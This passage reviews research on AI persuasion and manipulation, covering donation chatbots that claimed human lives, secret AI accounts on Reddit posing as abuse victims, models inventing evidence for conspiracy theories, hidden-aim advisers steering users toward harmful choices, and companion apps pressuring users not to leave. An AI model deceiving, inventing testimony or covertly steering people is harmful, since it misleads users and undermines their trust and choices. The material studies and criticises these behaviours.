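Whether an appeal is logical or emotional does not determine whether it is manipulative. The clinics exist to treat sick children, and someone who felt nothing on hearing about a child's illness would understand the charity less well. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account. The nurse's story becomes manipulative if she invents it, or if she uses it to make Tom feel responsible for a death he couldn't have prevented.

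Facts can mislead just as well. Suppose the charity runs 25 clinics, 20 of which have run out of medicine, and the nurse gives accurate figures for only the other five. Ruth may think hard about these figures and still come away with a false picture. Misleading people with true statements is usually called paltering. El-Sayed and colleagues list "cherry-picking" among the ways of altering the setting in which people choose. They rank this group in the middle for risk, below fearmongering and other pressure tactics, but say the ranking is inexact. A middle ranking may be too low for LLMs, which seem to persuade largely by making claims.

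The number of facts could also be a problem. El-Sayed and colleagues note that an argument in a language or jargon the audience can't follow is disguised manipulation. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in nine minutes might be doing something similar, since hardly anyone could check them all. A persuader who adds claims to impress people with their number is also exploiting a mental shortcut.

### Testing the ten strategies

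Each of the ten strategies from the 2019 donation conversations has both fair and unfair uses.

| Strategy | A fair use | A manipulative or deceptive use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical appeal | Shows what a typical donation achieves | Reports only the projects that worked |
| Emotion appeal | Describes the suffering that the charity relieves | Blames someone who can't afford to give |
| Credibility appeal | Cites a real rating and says who awarded it | Claims an award or a profession that the speaker doesn't have |
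| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a little because a little helps | Asks for a little only to make a larger request harder to refuse |
| Self-modelling | Mentions a gift the speaker has made | Promises to match a donation and doesn't |
| Personal story | Tells a true story and says how common such cases are | Invents the story, or passes off a rare case as typical |
| Donation information | Explains how the payment works | Leaves out that the payment repeats every month |
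| Source-related inquiry | Asks what the person knows about the charity, to fill the gaps | Looks for gaps in which false claims will be safe |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks about doubts in order to answer them | Collects statements of support to quote back after a refusal |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the person's life to find out what matters to them | Looks for a grief or fear to exploit |

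Foot-in-the-door is the hardest strategy to defend because the persuadee usually doesn't know that a second request is coming. If it works because people want to seem consistent, it exploits a tendency unrelated to the charity's merits. One possible defense is that most people expect fundraisers to ask for more and can always say no. This is fairly convincing for a charity's phone call, but less so for a chatbot that people have gone to for advice.

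The three inquiries are hard to judge for a different reason. A question can't be false, and the same wording can serve either purpose in the table. Whether a question was fair depends on how the persuader uses the answer, which may become clear only several messages later, if at all.

### Human claims in a machine's mouth

Some statements that are honest when a person makes them become false when a program repeats them. Jessie, the 2020 donation chatbot, told one user it wasn't sure what it would do if it were raising "my kids" in Syria. Shi and colleagues illustrate self-modelling with a promise to donate $2, and personal stories with a line about a brother who gave up birthday gifts. Jessie had no children, brother or pay. These falsehoods need not have been deliberate, since Jessie retrieved sentences that people had written about themselves, but the designers could have foreseen that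 some would be false.

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how common such lines are. They took about 100 lines from each of nine sources, most of them collections of conversations used to train dialogue systems, and asked crowd workers whether a machine could truthfully say them. Some workers imagined a humanoid robot and others a chatbot. The workers accepted almost every line from conversations about tasks such as restaurant bookings. They judged about half the sentences from a set of fictional character profiles to be impossible for a machine to say truthfully, along with about 10% of the persuaders' lines from the 2019 donation conversations.

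Persuaders in those conversations took at least ten turns. If each line had an independent ten per cent chance of being impossible, about 65% of ten-line conversations would contain at least one impossible line.

The figure is rough, because it comes from about 100 lines with around four ratings each, and the researchers discarded more than half of the surveys as unreliable. It may also be too low for any real chatbot, because the workers judged what a machine could truthfully say. A future robot with its own bank account could perhaps match a donation, but Jessie could do so only if the researchers paid on its behalf.

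In 2022, Gros and colleagues told GPT-3 in a prompt that it was an AI, but about 17% of its replies were still ones that a machine couldn't truthfully give. The researchers had picked conversations likely to draw out such replies. Today's models may do better, but they still have no personal experiences to share when a prompt instructs them to, as the storytelling prompt in the 2025 political experiments did.

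Most of these appeals have honest versions. A chatbot can tell a real person's story and attribute it to that person, as PersuaBot did with the sisters injured in Yemen. If a named donor has agreed to match gifts, it can say so. It could also report that 42% of the human persuaders in the 2019 study gave away some of their own pay. These versions may be less persuasive, since "I will match your donation" works partly because the speaker is making a sacrifice too.

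### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich went much further than Jessie's designers. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment.

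The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three versions of the system, which drafted 16 replies. An LLM compared the drafts in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The account posted the winning draft after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Version | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta (95% interval) |
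| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM guessed from their past posts | 18% (13% to 25%) |
| Generic | The post only | 17% (12% to 23%) |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5% to 14%) |
| Human commenters | | 3% (2% to 3%) |

Two of these results, that personal data added almost nothing and that training a model to imitate successful arguments didn't help, fit what controlled experiments had found. The comparison with humans is weaker. The researchers randomised posts among the AI versions but had no control over which posts people answered or how much effort they made, and many human comments may have been quick remarks. *Can AI Change Your View?* also excludes 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. A delta is also a public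 gesture of thanks, so it may overstate how much someone's opinion changed.

*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that, according to the moderators, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers' write-up doesn't mention these identities. The experiment can't show how much they contributed to persuasion, because it didn't include a version of the system that was barred from inventing them.

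This was deception by any of the definitions above. The false identities hid the fact that a machine was writing, and they also supplied false testimony. When an account speaks as a rape victim, a careful reader will count its testimony as evidence, so someone on the central route could have been misled more than someone who skipped the biography. The forum's users had asked for arguments against their views, but that didn't mean they had agreed to invented testimony.

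The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the study's importance justified breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. In its reply to the moderators, the university called the risks minimal and the insights important. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The moderators said OpenAI had taken a less harmful approach by testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data.

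Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee, and that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

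The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, and the researchers say no user ever raised the possibility that AI had written them. Some users may have had private doubts, but their silence still suggests that we shouldn't rely on users to spot undisclosed bots.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Persuading someone of something false is more clearly harmful than winning a debate about teachers' pay. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs can do this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an LLM randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

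The table shows how far beliefs moved on a 100-point scale for the models that mostly followed their instructions. The first three rows are for GPT-4o.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard version, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
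| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading these beliefs as at reducing them, and removing its safeguards made little difference. Claude, Gemini and Grok had explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude raised belief the most, though its share of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok. So few models can't prove much, but the result fits the finding from the political experiments that falsehoods aren't what makes LLMs persuasive.

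The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, people also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would post in favour of it by 23.9 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by less than nine points, whichever model was used. People seem more cautious about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe, though nobody posted anything.

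In the first two experiments, people rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them. But in a combined analysis of all four experiments, the model that argued against the theories got slightly better ratings. Either way, users' ratings would be a poor way to detect a chatbot that misleads them.

### Corrections and an instruction to be accurate

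After the conversation, the researchers told people in the pro-conspiracy group that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. One person was initially 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o's fabricated evidence raised that confidence to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%. On average, the correction in the first experiment lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started.

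These corrections took place under nearly ideal conditions. They came straight after the false claims, addressed each one and began with an admission that the AI had misled the person. Someone misled outside an experiment would rarely get any of these advantages. The experiments also don't show what would happen if the correction came weeks later, after the person had repeated the theory to friends.

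Instructing the model to be accurate is more practical, and it reduced the pro-conspiracy effect by about two-thirds without significantly weakening the case against the theories. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model not following its instructions to argue for the theories. In 14.8% of the pro-conspiracy conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

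Based on their figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much as noncompliance. For the overall average to be +4.6, the conversations in which the model did argue for the theory must have averaged about +7.8, compared with +11.9 for the standard version. Weaker arguments would then account for about four points of the drop and noncompliance for about three. This split is approximate because the model may have complied more often with the more plausible theories.

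The remaining effect is good evidence that accurate facts can mislead. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find few problems.

GPT-5.2 went further, even without an instruction to be accurate. When told to argue for the theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5% and refused in most of the rest. Belief fell by an average of 14.0 points in those conversations. A powerful model can resist this use, but the results for Claude, Gemini and Grok show that not all models do. An accuracy instruction also protects people only if the prompt's writer includes it, and a propagandist can leave it out.

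### Advisers with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants with hidden objectives. In the study, 233 people played a user with a problem and rated four possible solutions before and after at least ten turns with GPT-4o. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine. Others dealt with emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

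One solution was best and the other three were harmful. The harmful products were one that looked like an online scam, one that was over budget and had needless features, and one that was cheap at first but required a subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. The neutral one tried to help. The second had a secret target among the harmful options and earned 100 points if the user chose it, 50 if the user chose another harmful option and none if the user chose the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

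| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for products, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the assistant that had a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both sets of figures. Because the comparison is between a harmful adviser and a helpful one, the gap overstates how much worse off people were than if they had talked to nobody. The "harmful" rows also include people who only switched from one harmful option to another.

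Sabour and colleagues found that the list of tactics added nothing to the hidden objective, but they go too far in concluding that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. The second assistant's instructions also told it to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities before choosing an approach, so it already had a plan for manipulation. The comparison does show that GPT-4o didn't need anyone to name the tactics. The plain prompt in the political experiments was hard to beat for much the same reason.

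The manipulation was mostly pleasant, so a rule that treats unpleasant emotional appeals as the warning sign would have missed most of it. The third assistant's most common tactic was to make the user feel good, which it did in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about products. It tried guilt in only about 5% and 2%, respectively. More than three-quarters of the people who talked to the manipulative assistants called them helpful. Some did notice an ulterior motive, especially when discussing products, where 28.9% of those who faced the listed tactics mentioned one without being asked.

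### Google DeepMind's test of manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest study of harmful manipulation. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the prompt told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in the rest it told the model not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

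The researchers had an LLM look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when it didn't. If cues were spread evenly across replies, more than a third of five-reply conversations would contain at least one, even at the 8.8% rate.

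More manipulative cues didn't reliably increase persuasion. On policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. The manipulative prompt did better on some measures in the other two areas, strengthening people's existing views about investments and more often reversing their views about supplements. The less manipulative version was worse than the cards at strengthening views about supplements, perhaps because the cards looked like reviews by ordinary users.

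Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups or sowing doubt was associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons or assign individual cues at random. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, as human persuaders may have done in the 2019 donation conversations.

A more basic problem is that the list of cues omits cherry-picking and, apart from promises and urgency, false claims. A reply made up of carefully selected statistics would count as free of manipulation, although El-Sayed and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, name cherry-picking as a mechanism. The count mostly measures emotional and social pressure. The finding that such pressure adds little is useful, but it doesn't show how much selective or false claims misled people. The measures of belief and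 behaviour don't show this either, because they include any change of mind, whether manipulation or a good argument caused it.

Results for people in India also differed significantly from those for people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from British or American participants may not hold elsewhere.

### Role-play and small stakes

The fitness tracker and the damaged friendship in Sabour and colleagues' study were hypothetical, which could bias the results in either direction. People may accept advice in a role-play that they would check if their own money were at risk. But someone who is really in debt or has fallen out with a friend may be easier to exploit than someone reading about it, and the researchers excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness to protect them from distress.

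Akbulut and colleagues offered real but small incentives. In the policy experiments, Americans could give up some of a $3 bonus for a cause. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, and participants in the policy experiments couldn't leave the browser window to look them up. They therefore couldn't check with someone else, which is one of the main defences against a misleading adviser. We also can't tell from such small stakes whether people would hand over their savings or stop taking a medicine.

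Researchers can't ethically close this gap by causing serious harm, and the Zurich experiment shows what can happen when they test realistic deception without consent. The experiments also gave each adviser only a short time. A single conversation about a stranger's fitness tracker is a poor test of what worries El-Sayed and colleagues more, which is that influence can build up over a long relationship with a chatbot in steps too small to notice.

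## Persuasion in everyday use: audits and a field experiment

Most persuasion experiments use paid participants, but someone who opens a chatbot at home probably wants a recipe or advice about a difficult boss. A chatbot trying to persuade that user would have to do it during a conversation about something else, and the user could leave at any time. Researchers have studied persuasion under these conditions by auditing chatbots' replies in ordinary conversations and, in one field experiment, by giving a chatbot a hidden political aim for eight weeks.

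### Persuasive techniques in ordinary advice

Poungpeth and colleagues audited spontaneous persuasion using 40 popular questions from four Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work. An LLM played the person asking and followed up in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. One of five other LLMs answered, with either a minimal prompt or a prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Every combination of question, style, model and prompt was included, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

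Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. Although the replies were generated without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 contained at least one technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of replies and framing (presenting information in a particular light) in 34.3%. The researchers also labelled 372 of the top human-written comments on the same Reddit posts. Of these, 63.4% contained at least one technique and 22.6% contained a logical appeal.

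The audit's measure of persuasion applies to all but three of 7,657 replies, so it isn't very informative. A pharmacist who says to take a tablet with food because it can upset an empty stomach is making a logical appeal. If giving reasons counts as persuasion, nearly every helpful answer qualifies. The audit's figures point to this problem. Logical appeals were most common in answers to questions from the forum for simple explanations (82.0%), ahead of politics (75.9%), although someone who asks how something works usually has no opinion for the answer to change.

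Poungpeth and colleagues compared whole replies, so length could explain much of the gap between chatbots and people. In the lottery study by Maier and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers. If 63.4% of Reddit comments contain a technique and comments are independent, eight comments together would contain at least one technique 99.97% of the time, and five together would contain a logical appeal 72% of the time. An LLM could therefore produce figures like these even if it used techniques no more often per word than Reddit users do.

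Compared with the other prompt, the one that asked for persuasion raised logical appeals by only about eight percentage points, to 77.4%, and framing by 18. But the share of replies that invited the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. According to the ELM, weak arguments are less likely to hurt a persuader who stops inviting people to think. An auditor checking whether a chatbot has been set up to push a view might therefore learn more from whether it invites users to reflect than from how many reasons it gives.

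No real user read these replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled them, was also one of the five models audited. Some differences between topics still matter. In the mental health conversations, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. The researchers worry that so much encouragement could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help. The simulated user's style made little difference, but replies varied by model. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11 percentage points more often than average, and Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals nine points more often.

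### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A chatbot's influence is easier to judge when the user has said what they want. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, examines how companion apps, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers held 200 short conversations with each of six apps. After four exchanges they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people coded the reply.

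In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one emotionally manipulative tactic. The rates were 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a mental health and wellness app called Flourish, never used one. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed that it would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, pretended to hold the user back or ignored the goodbye.

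The result for Flourish suggests that companion apps can work without these tactics. The audit doesn't show that the other companies designed the tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may be clingy because their creators wrote them that way, though the effect on the user is much the same.

To measure that effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The chatbot replied with one of six messages chosen at random, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows the averages.

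| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
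| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline finding is that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is for the number of messages sent after the "one more thing" reply, and it looks so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote again. Time spent rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. A few extra messages are unsurprising, since people who are told there is one more thing will naturally ask what it is.

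People don't seem to have stayed longer because they were enjoying themselves. In a third experiment, the "one more thing" reply made people more curious than a neutral farewell did (an average rating of 68 out of 100, compared with 52), but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. The reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. Among people who kept writing after any of the manipulative replies in the first experiment, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

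The most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply, did not make people want to quit the app, whereas pretending to grab the user or claiming to exist only for them did. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people aren't very good at detecting manipulation of this kind. They do notice it to some extent, since they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. In a later summary of the research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent, so recognising the tactic seems to offer some protection.

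Both audits count emotional techniques, but they measure different things. Encouragement may help someone who has asked for help, whereas a companion app that claims to suffer when the user leaves is pressuring them to stay after they have said they want to go. Only the app's behavior is clearly manipulation by most definitions.

### From Grok to a hidden instruction

Companies could also use their chatbots to change users' political views. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics, including baseball and sinus treatments. Users could hardly miss these claims, but a more careful company might have its chatbot wait until a topic came up naturally and then favor one side slightly.

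Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this quieter approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants first used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. Many had asked their previous chatbot to write a note of their preferences for the new one to use.

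In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups:

1. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
2. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction.
3. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

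Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. Politicians rarely discuss it, so many Americans don't have firm views, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. An AI company might also want to promote it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, has studied cash payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The model had a hidden instruction to mention UBI in passing when a conversation touched on topics like jobs, taxes or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted. Another model checked each mention. If it judged a mention in a reply's closing paragraph to be forced, the program deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

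### How often the argument reached anyone

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter UBI at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the first group had seen at least one mention. UBI came up in about 3.4% of their conversations, or roughly two of the average person's 65.

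The chatbot also argued more readily for UBI than against it. People with the pro-UBI version had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned UBI, compared with 1.8 for people with the anti-UBI version. Arguments against UBI often began by acknowledging its benefits.

Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. The hidden arguments changed the vote by one percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) for the open conversation.

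The smaller effect only just passed the researchers' registered test for statistical significance, and its 95% interval runs from zero to 0.069. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment, each with one question instead of three, detected no effect. The hidden arguments may therefore have had no effect, and any effect they did have was almost certainly small.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

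One obvious explanation is that many people never saw an argument. The usual way to adjust for this is to divide the average effect by the increase in the share of people who did. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% above partly because some mentions of UBI didn't take that side. The adjusted effect is:

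0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Suppose the instruction exposed 51 of every 100 people to the argument, and the other 49 didn't change their opinions. An average shift of 0.034 across all 100 then means an average shift of about 0.07 among the 51. This calculation assumes the instruction could affect opinions only through those conversations and didn't stop anyone from having one.

Even after the adjustment, the effect is only about a fifth as large as in an open conversation, so rarity alone doesn't explain the gap. The hidden arguments were also brief. In a typical conversation with a hidden argument, the sentences mentioning UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

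Timing seems to matter too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people had encountered a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. The hidden arguments had a larger effect among the 24% of respondents who'd had a conversation in the previous 24 hours in which UBI could have come up. The table shows how the gap narrows.

| What the figure measures | Effect (standard deviations) |
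| --- | --- |
| Hidden arguments, everyone assigned to them | 0.034 |
| Hidden arguments, adjusted for people they never reached | 0.07 |
| The same, for people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |

The first two steps each double the effect, and the last multiplies it by about 2.6. This breakdown is rough, because people with a recent opening may differ from everyone else in other ways. But it suggests that rarity, fading and the brevity of the arguments each account for a substantial part of the tenfold gap. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how quickly the open conversation's effect faded, but they cancelled it because the hidden arguments had so little effect. If the open conversation's effect had faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025, about 0.14 would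 have remained after a month, which is twice the adjusted effect of the hidden arguments rather than five times.

Velez and colleagues also argue that more exposure didn't increase the effect. They used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, yet the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. This is weak evidence, because if every such conversation had added the same amount, the effect would have differed between those two groups by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment was too small to detect.

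### Slanted answers about social media

A smaller test on the same platform, run before the main experiment, had a clearer effect. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions about social media and mental health, either to argue that social media is beneficial and not volunteer any harms, or to give a balanced account. They paid participants to discuss social media with it, so the topic was certain to come up.

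People who talked to the slanted version were afterwards 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those who talked to the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for another five weeks before fading to almost nothing. The clearest lasting change was that people who had talked to the slanted version remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

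The researchers present this as evidence that a hidden prompt can work when the topic comes up. The social media instruction was also much stronger than the UBI one. It let the chatbot make a full case and steer web searches towards supporting evidence, while the UBI instruction limited it to a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues hadn't registered this test in advance, and they compared the effect with that of a balanced answer, not with no conversation. Even so, the result suggests that a company would persuade people more effectively by slanting its answers to questions they already ask than by finding excuses to raise a topic.

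### What users noticed

People who got the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more inclined to persuade (by 0.13). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Bias and persuasion were far more noticeable in the open conversation, with differences of 1.28 and 1.55 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion has a commercial cost, because it can drive users away. Their evidence is modest. The differences for the hidden arguments were little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and trust in the chatbot didn't fall. People didn't send significantly fewer messages either. But they earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so the experiment couldn't really test whether they would have left.

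The consent form had also warned participants that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users. But an average rating can't show whether anyone realized that the chatbot had an aim concerning UBI in particular. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, most people didn't report noticing the chatbot's bias.

### How often people talk politics with chatbots

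A company that waits for users to bring up politics may get few chances to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, of 250,000 conversations between Claude and US users in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Of these conversations, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01%, or about 25, asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%.

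On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5%, so there were more opportunities to bring up UBI than most political topics.

These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ever talk politics with a chatbot must be higher. If every conversation had the same 0.51% chance of being about an election, someone who had 80 conversations over eight weeks would have about a one-in-three chance of discussing an election at least once. In practice, a small group of politically engaged people probably accounts for many of the conversations about elections. Velez and colleagues point out that such people's opinions are usually the hardest to change.

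### The dispute over real-world effects

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which Kalla also co-wrote, divides persuasion into two steps, in which people must first "receive" a message and then "accept" it. Most experiments guarantee that people receive the message and measure whether they accept it, and the dispute is largely about how much that matters.

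Simon (2026) accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that chatbots can change minds and even beat professional canvassers at raising money, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with paid participants. But Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part, arguing that it is harder to get someone's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold.

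Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds hardly any effects of AI persuasion outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet they lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of reach. Tadepalli argues that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source.

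The election results are weak evidence about chatbots. A generated advertisement is a fixed message, and elections depend on so many things that a shift of a point or two towards the Republicans could have gone unnoticed. Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. One campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

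Those figures help explain how a chatbot can be very persuasive in an experiment but have no noticeable effect in an election. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters. About 17,000 reply, and between 1,700 and 3,400 of them have a long conversation. If each long conversation had the 21-point effect of the open conversation about UBI, the campaign would gain about 360 to 710 votes, or at most 0.07% of the people it texted. Even if every reply led to a conversation that effective, the gain would be under 0.4%. The true figure would probably be lower, since people have firmer views about candidates than about UBI.

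The effect can still be useful to a campaign despite low reach, because texting another million people with a chatbot may cost little. The effects found in experiments also aren't limited to obscure policies. Simon describes an experiment in which people talked to an AI that supported a leading candidate during elections in the US, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed their preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, although these people had agreed to take part.

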